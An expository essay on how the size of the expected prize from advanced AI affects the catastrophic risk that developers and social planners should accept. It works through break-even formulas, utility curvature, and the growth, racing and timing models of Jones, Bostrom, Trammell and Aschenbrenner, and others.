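# How the Size of the Expected Prize Affects the Catastrophic Risk AI Developers Accept

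## What the prize is and how acceptable risk is calculated

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build AI systems that outperform human experts at most kinds of work. Success could bring faster economic growth and new medicines, and might also give the first company or country to achieve it a commanding lead over its rivals. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think the same systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares AI's potential benefits to those of electricity and its dangers to those of nuclear weapons, and thinks AI may exceed both.

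Developers of advanced AI and those who govern them have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for the gains. Larger expected gains could raise the acceptable risk, because there is more to win, or lower it, because there is more to lose. Whether it rises or falls depends on exactly what has grown, and can be worked out with a short calculation.

### The break-even risk

In the simplest version of the choice, a developer can either follow a safe plan or gamble, for example by training a system more powerful than it knows how to control. The safe plan leaves it with a known amount, its fallback. If the gamble works, the developer gets the prize, which is everything it expects to have if advanced AI succeeds without a catastrophe. With probability p, the gamble ends in a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the fallback.

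Write u(x) for the value the developer places on ending up with x, and set the value of a catastrophe at zero. The safe plan is worth u(safe) for certain. The gamble is worth u(prize) with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its average value is (1 − p) × u(prize). It is worth taking as long as

(1 − p) × u(prize) ≥ u(safe),

and the highest p that satisfies the condition is

break-even risk = 1 − u(safe) / u(prize).

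The fraction u(safe)/u(prize) is the share of the possible winnings that the developer already has. A developer that has 90 percent of what it could win should accept at most a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and one that has 10 percent can rationally accept a risk of up to 90 percent.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives the same expression for a whole society. He imagines an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone when it is adopted, and his cutoff for acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without the AI to welfare with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of income. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching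 it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

A break-even risk is useful only when compared with an estimate of the actual risk, and those estimates vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, but uses a baseline of 75 percent, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave for development at full speed with no restraint. The two figures estimate different things, so neither refutes the other. A developer with a break-even risk of 90 percent would go ahead under either estimate, but the decision of a developer with a break-even risk of 8 percent would depend on which one is right.

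### Why a larger prize may not justify much more risk

The table below applies the formula to a few cases, in arbitrary units of money. In the third column, value is proportional to money, so 100 is worth ten times as much as 10. The fourth column uses u(x) = x/(x + 10), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

| Safe plan | Prize | Break-even risk, value proportional to money | Break-even risk, u(x) = x/(x + 10) |
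|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 10 | unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 8% |
| 20 | 200 | 90% | 30% |

In the first four rows, the safe plan stays at 10 and only the prize grows. The acceptable risk rises in both columns, so a larger prize justifies more risk. In the third column it keeps rising toward 100%, so a developer that values money in this way will accept any risk short of certain ruin if the prize is large enough.

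The function in the fourth column is an example of bounded utility, in which even infinite wealth has only a finite value, here 1. Ten units give the developer half of that maximum and 100 units give it 91 percent, so going from 100 to infinity can add only the last 9 percent. Because the safe plan provides half of the maximum, the developer should never accept more than a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, however large the prize. For any bounded function, the highest risk a prize can justify is one minus the ratio of the safe plan's value to the maximum.

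Economists usually use a single number, the curvature, written gamma, to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Utility has a ceiling only if gamma is above 1. Jones sets the scale using how much Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying, which implies that a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption. If gamma is 2, an average American's year is worth 6 on this scale and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Infinite wealth would then justify up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction, about 14 percent, if the alternative is to stay at today's living standard forever. If gamma is 3, it would justify up to one in thirteen. Jones's full growth model, in which living standards also rise without AI, gives even lower figures.

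With gamma at 1 or below, his risk cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, a result he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds a divide at 1. When gamma is above 1, a social planner tolerates very little extinction risk however much AI speeds up growth. When it is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends on the size of the gain.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* objected that the conclusion is already in the premise: people who care little about enormously good or terrible futures will give up little to reach or avoid them. That is a fair description of the mathematics, because a bounded utility function assumes that beyond some point the size of the prize stops mattering. But an unbounded function implies that a good enough outcome would justify a 99.9 percent chance of killing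 everyone, which few people would accept. I doubt the data can settle which to use, since estimates of curvature come from choices people make at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed anyone choosing between great wealth and a thousand times more.

The acceptable risk also depends on how the developer measures outcomes. Bostrom measures them in years of healthy life and takes 0.26, well below 1, as a typical curvature from health economics. This lowers his cutoff only from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

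### Gains already received and gains still to come

The fifth row of the table keeps the prize at 100 but raises the value of the safe plan from 10 to 50, representing a developer that has had some success and now has much more to lose. Its break-even risk falls from 90 percent to 50 percent if value is proportional to money, and from 45 percent to about 8 percent under the bounded function. The rest of the analysis depends on two effects. A larger prospective prize raises the break-even risk, while realised gains, the benefits a decision-maker has already received, lower it because the next gamble puts them at stake.

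"The gains from AI are growing" can mean that the fallback is growing or that the prize is. A company whose revenue has tripled in a year has more to lose than before, and its investors will probably see the growth as a sign of a larger market ahead. In the last row of the table, the fallback and the prize both double, from 10 and 100 to 20 and 200. With value proportional to money, the break-even risk stays at 90 percent. Under the bounded function, it drops from 45 percent to 30 percent, and no prize can bring it back to 45 percent, because a developer with a fallback of 20 already has two thirds of the maximum value.

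The same reasoning applies to people and countries. In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with consumption when gamma is 1 or more, so poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for much higher living standards. Bostrom likewise concludes that old, sick or poor people should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable now. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a society that grows richer will "pivot to safety", giving up some growth for a better chance of survival, and the pivot is stronger when the value of extra consumption falls faster.

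These results assume that the catastrophe would destroy the gains already realised. Extinction would destroy them, but a lesser disaster might not. Suppose a founder has 40 units saved that would survive any failure of the company, and then faces the original choice between a further 10 for certain and a gamble on a further 100. Under the bounded function, the founder's break-even risk is 75 percent, against 45 percent for someone with no such savings. The savings make the gamble more attractive because the founder keeps them even if it fails. Whether past success should make a developer more careful therefore depends on how severe a catastrophe it is considering.

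### When the size of the prize cancels

If value is proportional to money, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the break-even risk. A safe plan worth 10 and a prize worth 100 become 100 and 1,000, so the ratio in the formula stays the same. Similarly, in Jones's simplest model, neither the size of the population nor the rate at which society discounts the future affects the decision, because each scales the gains from growth and the loss from extinction equally. Even a very large prize gives no reason to accept more risk if everything at stake has grown in proportion.

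A larger prize changes the acceptable risk only if something else, such as the fallback or the ceiling on utility, has not grown in proportion. Under a bounded utility function, multiplying all payoffs by the same factor moves the safe plan closer to the ceiling and lowers the break-even risk.

In a race, the risk a developer accepts often depends on how the winner's payoff compares with the losers'. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. It assigns every team a value of 1 for its own success and 0 for a disaster, so a prize of a billion dollars and a prize of a trillion both enter the model as 1. The value to a team of a rival's success is 1 minus "enmity". If the winner gets 100 and each loser gets 20, enmity is 0.8. If the winner's payoff doubles and the losers' stays the same, enmity rises to 0.9, and the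 teams take more risk. If both payoffs double, enmity and risk stay the same.

Gan's model of competing AI companies has the same property in a different form. Every company that survives keeps its own business, whether or not it wins the race, and the winner also collects a commercial prize. Multiplying both values by ten doesn't change any company's best choice. But when Gan shrinks the contested prize from half of the industry's total value to a quarter, with the contest otherwise unchanged, the computed probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 49 percent. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast, but they show that risk in the model depends on the prize's share of total value rather than its absolute size.

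A developer has little reason to count the losses of outsiders, but counting them can lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost other people 900, that they gain nothing from success, and that value is proportional to money. A developer choosing between a gamble for 100 and a safe 10 breaks even at a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. If the loss to others is counted, the gamble is worth taking only up to a 9 percent risk. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the harm to others stays at 900, this limit rises to 52 percent. A larger prize can therefore justify more risk for society as a whole, provided that the harm does not grow too.

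Many models deliberately omit these outside losses because they describe firms that ignore them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that lose only their future profits in a disaster. They note that firms that considered social losses would find it easier to slow down together.

### What a developer should accept and what it does accept

The break-even risk is the highest risk a decision-maker should accept given its values, which people can dispute. Bostrom counts only the years of people now alive in calculating his 97 percent. Jones points out that his calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is far worse, and he accepts that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

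Only evidence about developers' behaviour can show how much risk they actually accept. A company's risk tolerance is the level of catastrophic risk it will take on, whether or not anyone has written it down. This may be higher than the break-even risk because managers underestimate the danger or fear a rival, or lower because they refuse to gamble with other people's lives, however large the prize. Even companies that calculate perfectly can end up with more risk than they want. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies run a 75 percent risk, but a rule that bound all of them and maximised their combined payoff would reduce it to 6 percent.

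People who write about AI safety often assume that a developer's risk tolerance is fixed. If they are right, a safer training method lets the developer go faster until the danger returns to its previous level. If tolerance changes, part of the safety gain can remain. In Gan's model, for example, racing companies offset between 26 and 34 percent of a safety gain by speeding up.

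## Economic growth models: how much extinction risk richer societies accept

Economists who study this choice usually imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants to maximize a society's total welfare. Jones builds two models of this kind in a working paper that became the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024) a year later. In one, the planner decides how long to keep a dangerous AI running, and in the other, whether to adopt it at all.

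### Running a dangerous AI until life becomes too valuable

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, say 10 percent a year, and there is a hazard δ, say 1 percent a year, that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the timing by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

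e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer brings a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole value of life at the current level of consumption. It also raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost and the benefit are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, which is about 6 times yearly consumption in the United States today. Jones takes a typical American figure of $10 million for preventing one death, spreads it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, and divides by yearly consumption of $40,000. At the utility curvatures he uses, this value rises with income, so each year of growth makes the next year of running the AI less worthwhile, and eventually it is better to stop.

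With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the right side is 10, so society should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. Under log utility (gamma = 1), that value is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. The logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption, and it reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. Society then switches the AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction.

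If the hazard is 2 percent, the right side is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so neither society should run the AI at all. Curvature doesn't affect this first decision, which requires only that growth be more than six times the hazard. Jones says he made up both hazards for illustration, so the drop from 33 percent to nothing mainly shows that a society with log utility would be risking a great deal on a number nobody knows. In slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) wonders whether the 33 percent describes entrepreneurs, who may not be very risk averse.

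In this model, a larger prize means a faster growth rate. The table shows the stopping rule's results for several growth rates, with the hazard held at 1 percent a year.

| Growth while the AI runs | Total extinction risk accepted, log utility | Total extinction risk accepted, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 33% | 4.4% |
| 17% | 48% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 55% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 61% | 2.6% |

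Under log utility, the accepted risk keeps rising with the prize, toward a limit of about 63 percent. When gamma is 2, it peaks at 5.4 percent and then falls, because very fast growth gives people most of what they could want within a few years, and after that they have little reason to keep running the AI. The decline depends on the hazard staying at 1 percent however fast the economy grows, which may be optimistic.

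The stopping point is a level of income, so a society that starts above it should never switch the AI on. With a gamma of 2 and a 1 percent hazard, that level is only 1.57 times the average American's consumption today. A log-utility society that starts twice as rich as today's United States would still run the AI for 33 years and accept a 28 percent risk.

### One gamble for a permanent gain

The second model, which produces Jones's break-even risk, puts all the danger at the moment of adoption and assumes faster growth forever if people survive it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner gives each future year 2 percent less weight than the one before. Half of this discount is because of deaths and half is because of impatience, after allowing for births.

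When gamma is 2, a year at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2 percent a year, is worth 7/0.02, or 350. The 1/c term reduces this by 25 if consumption grows by 2 percent a year, as it does without AI, and by 8.3 if it grows by 10 percent, as it does with AI. Total welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption removes the 1/c term and raises welfare to 350, for a break-even risk of 7.1 percent. Even an infinite prize adds only 25, because ordinary growth already provides 325 of the maximum 350.

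The next table gives the cutoffs for several curvatures. Jones does not tabulate the row for gamma 1.5 or the column for doubled income, so those figures are calculated from his formulas, and the rest are his.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, starting income doubled | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
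| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 12% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 27% | 27% |

Near log utility, moving from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk from 35 to 93 percent. The same change adds about two percentage points at gamma 2 and less than one at gamma 3. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a gamma of 1.5 as a central estimate from the macroeconomic literature. At that value, a society should accept a 10 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth, which is twice as much as at gamma 2 and less than a third as much as near log utility.

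### How much a richer starting point matters

For infinite consumption, Jones's equation for the cutoff has two factors:

break-even risk = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r).

Here v is the value of a year of life today, g₀ is the growth rate without AI, and r is the 2 percent discount rate on future years. The first factor captures realised gains. When γ is above 1, this factor is inversely proportional to income raised to the power γ − 1, so doubling income halves the cutoff at γ = 2 and quarters it at γ = 3. The second factor is smaller when ordinary growth is fast, since a society that is getting rich anyway gains less from AI.

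In these models, richer societies accept less extinction risk. At gamma 2, the highest risk today's United States would accept is 7.1 percent (1/7 × 1/2). Doubling income raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 and lowers this cutoff to 3.6 percent (1/14 × 1/2). At gamma 3, the same doubling raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 25.5 and lowers the cutoff from 2.6 to 0.6 percent. A society half as rich as today's United States would accept 14 percent at gamma 2 and 10 percent at gamma 3.

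In this range of curvatures, realised gains affect the acceptable risk more than the size of the prize does. At gamma 2, a society that has doubled its income should accept less risk for infinite consumption (3.6 percent) than it should have accepted for 10 percent growth before the doubling (4.9 percent). Doubling takes 35 years at 2 percent growth and seven at 10 percent, so safe uses of AI that speed up growth could lower the acceptable risk from dangerous uses quite quickly.

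Log utility gives the opposite pattern. With 10 percent growth on offer, doubling starting income lowers the cutoff only from about 36 to 34 percent, while a larger prize changes it a great deal. Much of the practical importance of Jones's result depends on whether measured values of life rise with income as steeply as a gamma of 2 or 3 requires, which is an empirical question.

### The exception for longer lives

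When the utility function is highly curved, even infinite wealth is worth little because it only improves years that are already good. The value of extra years of life isn't limited in this way. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units, since both change the chance that a person is alive next year. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles to 200 years, and the acceptable extinction risk rises to between 25 and 30 percent for curvatures (gamma) of 2 and 3.

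Most of that comes from the lower death rate alone. Future years are now discounted by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2, so a constant stream of good years is worth a third more. A society that gained nothing else should accept a risk of about 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. When gamma is 2 and the prize is infinite consumption and a halved death rate, doubling income lowers the acceptable risk from 30 to 28 percent, but no further increase in income takes it below 25 percent.

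In these models, the kind of benefit AI brings matters as much as its size. A developer that expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease has a much better case for taking risks than one that expects it to make people richer. But this case assumes that the dangerous AI is the only route to the cures. If ordinary medicine had already halved the death rate, people would live longer even without the dangerous AI, and a society with a gamma of 2 should accept only about a 6 percent extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption. In his 2025 slides, Jones raises the option of concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

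Placing more weight on the distant future lowers the cutoff, the highest extinction risk society accepts, if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it if AI does. In the first case, a lower discount rate means a catastrophe destroys more value, while even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount of utility to each year. When Jones lowers the rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption at gamma 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the rate does. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent.

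The 91 percent comes from the ratio of two very small effective discount rates, 0.05 percent with longer lives and 0.55 percent without them, which makes the future worth eleven times as much. Part of that increase comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In another of his examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, which is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

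### Spending some of the gains on safety

So far, the planner can only accept or refuse the danger. Societies can also pay to reduce it. Jones says his earlier paper *Life and Growth* (2016) argued that as people get richer, they may want to slow growth or steer innovation toward life-saving technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this idea into a forecast of how the hazard changes over time.

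In their model, technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that society could consume. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, through bans on dangerous processes or through services such as pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. With α above zero, better technology is more dangerous if society gives up nothing. With β larger than α, society can reduce the danger without becoming poorer, by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

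Early on, extra consumption is valuable and the future is not yet worth much, so the planner's best policy is to consume everything, even as the hazard rises. Once people are rich enough, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of income to reduce the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in the hazard an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

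Their simulation sets gamma at 1.5, technology growth at 2 percent a year and today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. With these settings, their formulas imply that consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because the rest of the growth goes to safety, and that the hazard shrinks by 0.4 percent a year. Well before society starts spending on safety, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but once that spending has begun, doubling it lowers the hazard by about 13 percent. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if gamma is above 1. At 1, the hazard falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and below 1 it never approaches zero.

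In Jones's models, society gets faster growth only by taking the gamble, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model growth arrives anyway. The prospect of a richer future then makes the planner more careful today, because a catastrophe would destroy that future. The same forecast of AI-driven abundance can therefore justify more risk or less, depending on whether the abundance requires taking the risk. A government that believes it will share in the gains whichever company builds the technology is closer to the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

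Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up all technology usually lowers total risk, since society spends less time at each dangerous level and reaches the wealthier, safer period sooner. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* starts from a similar effect of wealth but argues that safety deserves more weight relative to faster growth, other things being equal.

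The difference depends partly on where the danger comes from. Moving on quickly helps if the danger comes from living with a given technology, but may not help if it comes from introducing new technology. Faster growth raises this second kind of risk when the danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a passage from the later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), as reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The abstract of that version criticises earlier models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

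That criticism can change Jones's cutoffs considerably. Suppose society without AI faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other sources, and a successful AI would remove it. This has the same effect as a lower death rate, and at gamma 2 it raises the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth from 4.9 to about 9.6 percent. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that the benefit would be so large. They think the background risk is far smaller than the risk from a misaligned AI, and that AI could increase the background risk by making pathogens easier to design or nuclear escalation more likely.

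How much society should spend depends on how much danger the money can remove. In Jones's 2025 model, a society facing a one-time risk chooses the share s of its income to spend on reducing that risk, and the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of future life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent increase in spending. The last term measures the value of future life in years of current consumption, which Jones puts at 180 or more. His baseline risk is 1 percent over ten years, and he assumes spending a full year's GDP would cut it to 0.75 percent. Because he is unsure of all these values, he draws them at random ten million times. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 percent, even though the planner places no value on future generations. It rises to 18.4 percent if the planner gives some weight to future people,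 and to 20.7 percent if the baseline risk can be as high as 10 percent.

Results vary widely around the average. In a third of the baseline runs, the best amount of safety spending is zero, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Nobody has good data on how well safety spending works, and Jones draws that parameter from almost its full possible range. As a sanity check, he offers a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

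A larger prize can make a planner more willing both to gamble and to pay for safety. Under log utility and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find that raising AI-driven growth from 5 to 40 percent lifts the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 9 to 53 percent. With the faster growth, the planner would also give up 91 percent of consumption every year, rather than 71 percent, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. A planner who could pay for safety would do so before accepting a risk near 53 percent, so the highest acceptable risk is a poor guide to the risk a society should run when it has other options.

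### How much depends on the assumptions

All of these models set the value of being dead at zero. That is harmless in itself, but the modeller must then decide how far above zero to put life today. Jones bases this on the value of a year of life, which he puts at 6, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose settings that put it at 4. Using 4 instead of 6 raises Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption at gamma 2 from 7.1 to 10 percent.

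Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at the subsistence level, the consumption below which a person would die. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, they find that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of about 45 percent at gamma 1, 0.28 percent at gamma 1.5 and 0.001 percent at gamma 2. The last two figures are far below Jones's, mostly because Growiec and Prettner set the zero point so low. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at gamma 1.5 and about 47,000 at gamma 2. With Jones's value of 6 years and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk is about 16 percent at gamma 1.5 and 8 percent at gamma 2. People don't pay hundreds of years' consumption for a year of life, so the 0.28 percent figure is hard to accept as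 an estimate, but the acceptable risk falls as gamma rises in both calculations.

The evidence on the curvature of utility is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Growiec and Prettner point out that in these models one number, gamma, determines both people's willingness to shift consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and that nobody knows how closely the two are related. They therefore treat their results with caution. Evidence on ordinary choices reasonably supports a gamma of 1.5 to 2, but applying that range to extinction is an assumption.

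Jones also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner give a biological reason why people may see it as worse. Families and populations can recover from individual deaths by having children, but they can't recover from extinction, so evolution would favour more caution about risks that everyone shares. Jones's result that people would accept more risk in exchange for longer lives depends heavily on this assumption, because it weighs deaths from extinction directly against individual deaths. If extinction carried an extra loss as large as society's entire welfare without AI, the acceptable risk at gamma 2 would fall from 29 to 17 percent for 10 percent growth and a halved death rate, and from 4.9 to 2.5 percent for 10 percent growth alone.

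Finally, no planner makes the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, people whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. In their terms, this is like lowering gamma to 1 or below, where the size of the prize matters most. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk also depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected to the claim that wealth makes societies safer, since countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, a fear that need not fade as they grow richer.

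## Timing models: whether to take a larger prize later

In Jones's one-time gamble, the planner must take the risk now or give up the gains forever. Most developers can also wait a year or two while researchers make the system safer. This raises the standard for launching, because launching today has to be better than both the safe plan and launching next year at a lower risk. Whether a larger prize then justifies more waiting or less depends on the losses from delay.

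### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose that a developer launching today wins a prize worth V with probability 1 − p, and causes a catastrophe and gets nothing with probability p. If p falls while safety work continues, the benefit of waiting a year is the yearly fall in p multiplied by V.

Sometimes a delay costs a fixed share of the prize. A government that values next year's gains 2 percent less than this year's loses 2 percent of the prize for each year it waits. It would have collected the prize only with probability 1 − p, so if r is the share lost, the expected cost is r(1 − p)V. The government should wait as long as

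yearly fall in p > r(1 − p).

V cancels from both sides, so the best length of time to wait is the same for a billion-dollar prize as for a trillion-dollar one. If r is 2 percent and the current risk is 10 percent, waiting longer is worthwhile only if the risk is falling by more than 1.8 percentage points a year. A rival that will not wait raises r, because each year of delay then adds a chance of losing the whole prize to that rival.

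Other delays cost a fixed amount. A company that holds back a finished model still pays for staff and data centres, and those bills don't depend on what the model will earn. If they come to k a year, the company should wait as long as the yearly fall in the risk p, multiplied by the prize V, exceeds k. With bills of $1 billion and a prize of $100 billion, the risk has to be falling by more than 1 percentage point a year. With a prize of $1 trillion, it has to be falling by more than 0.1 points. A company with a prize ten times larger should therefore keep waiting for yearly safety gains a tenth as large, so it launches at a lower risk.

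Waiting can also be pleasant. People who postpone a dangerous technology carry on with their ordinary lives, so they lose only the difference between the new life and the old one. Let A be the value of carrying on as now forever, and let r be the rate at which delay erodes the value of the future. They should wait as long as

yearly fall in p > r(1 − A/V − p).

Here 1 − A/V is the break-even risk when the choice is between launching now and never launching. The rule multiplies r by the gap between this break-even risk and the current risk. A larger prize widens the gap, which favors waiting less, and a better present life narrows it, which favors waiting more. If the current risk is above the break-even risk, waiting is better than launching even if safety work has stalled.

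The next table applies the three rules to a current risk of 10 percent, with r at 2 percent, k at 1 and A at 50.

| What a year's delay costs | Fall in risk that justifies waiting, prize of 100 | Fall in risk that justifies waiting, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the prize | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 points a year |
| A fixed amount | 1 point a year | 0.1 points a year |
| A share of the prize, less a good life in the meantime | 0.8 points a year | 1.7 points a year |

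In the last row, the required fall cannot exceed 1.8 points, however large the prize, because an infinite prize makes the present life negligible and leaves only r(1 − p). All three rules compare launching now with waiting one more year, so they can mislead if safety work is about to speed up. In that case, it may be worth waiting through a slow year to reach a fast one.

### Prizes that are larger because they last longer

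A future can be ten times more valuable because each year is ten times better or because it lasts ten times as long. If each year is better, a year's delay loses ten times as much value. If the future only lasts longer, a year's delay loses the same amount as before while the prize grows, so the larger prize is a reason for patience.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied this reasoning to the whole future of humanity and concluded that even very long delays could be best if they lowered the risk of extinction. His conclusion assumes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the total value, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

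The loss from delay is larger than this if something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it lowers total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others combined. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), as Bostrom summarises it, the best launch date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement has dropped to the background hazard. This is the fixed-share rule, with r as the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If r is 0.1 percent, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today, and the risk from AI is 10 percent, humanity should wait as long as the AI risk is falling by more than 0.09 percentage points a year. The size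 of the future again drops out of the calculation, but the required fall is a twentieth of the 1.8 points above.

A similar logic can apply to disasters short of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back and would go on causing damage. Society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming with each year that passes without one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and extend it slowly.

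Keeping a sector on the old technology for one more year costs a year of extra output. Adopting too early may lock the sector into a net loss that grows as the technology improves. Faster growth makes that loss larger without changing this year's extra output, so the planner should hold back more. The planner adopts the technology in a sector only if the possible damage, measured in multiples of what the sector would produce with it, is below

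L = 1 + (discount rate − growth rate of the new technology) × M.

M depends on how far ahead the new technology is, how likely a disaster is and how often sectors get stuck, but not on how fast the technology grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, which grows by 1 percent a year, and that the discount rate is 5 percent. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, arriving at a rate of 10 percent a year, and half of the sectors would get stuck. M is then 37.5. If the new technology grows by 3 percent a year, the planner will risk damage of up to 1.75 times output. If it grows by 4 percent, the limit is 1.375 times output. As growth approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero.

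This result holds only if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity and at least as large as the output it produces. If the damage is smaller than output, a stuck sector still yields a net benefit, so faster growth favours adoption. The abstract of the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), omits the condition that the damage be large. If a disaster destroys exactly what a stuck sector produces, the growth rate has no effect on the rule. Whether extinction counts as worse than that depends on how much more a life is worth than the output it produces, so the result doesn't automatically apply to the risks in Jones's models.

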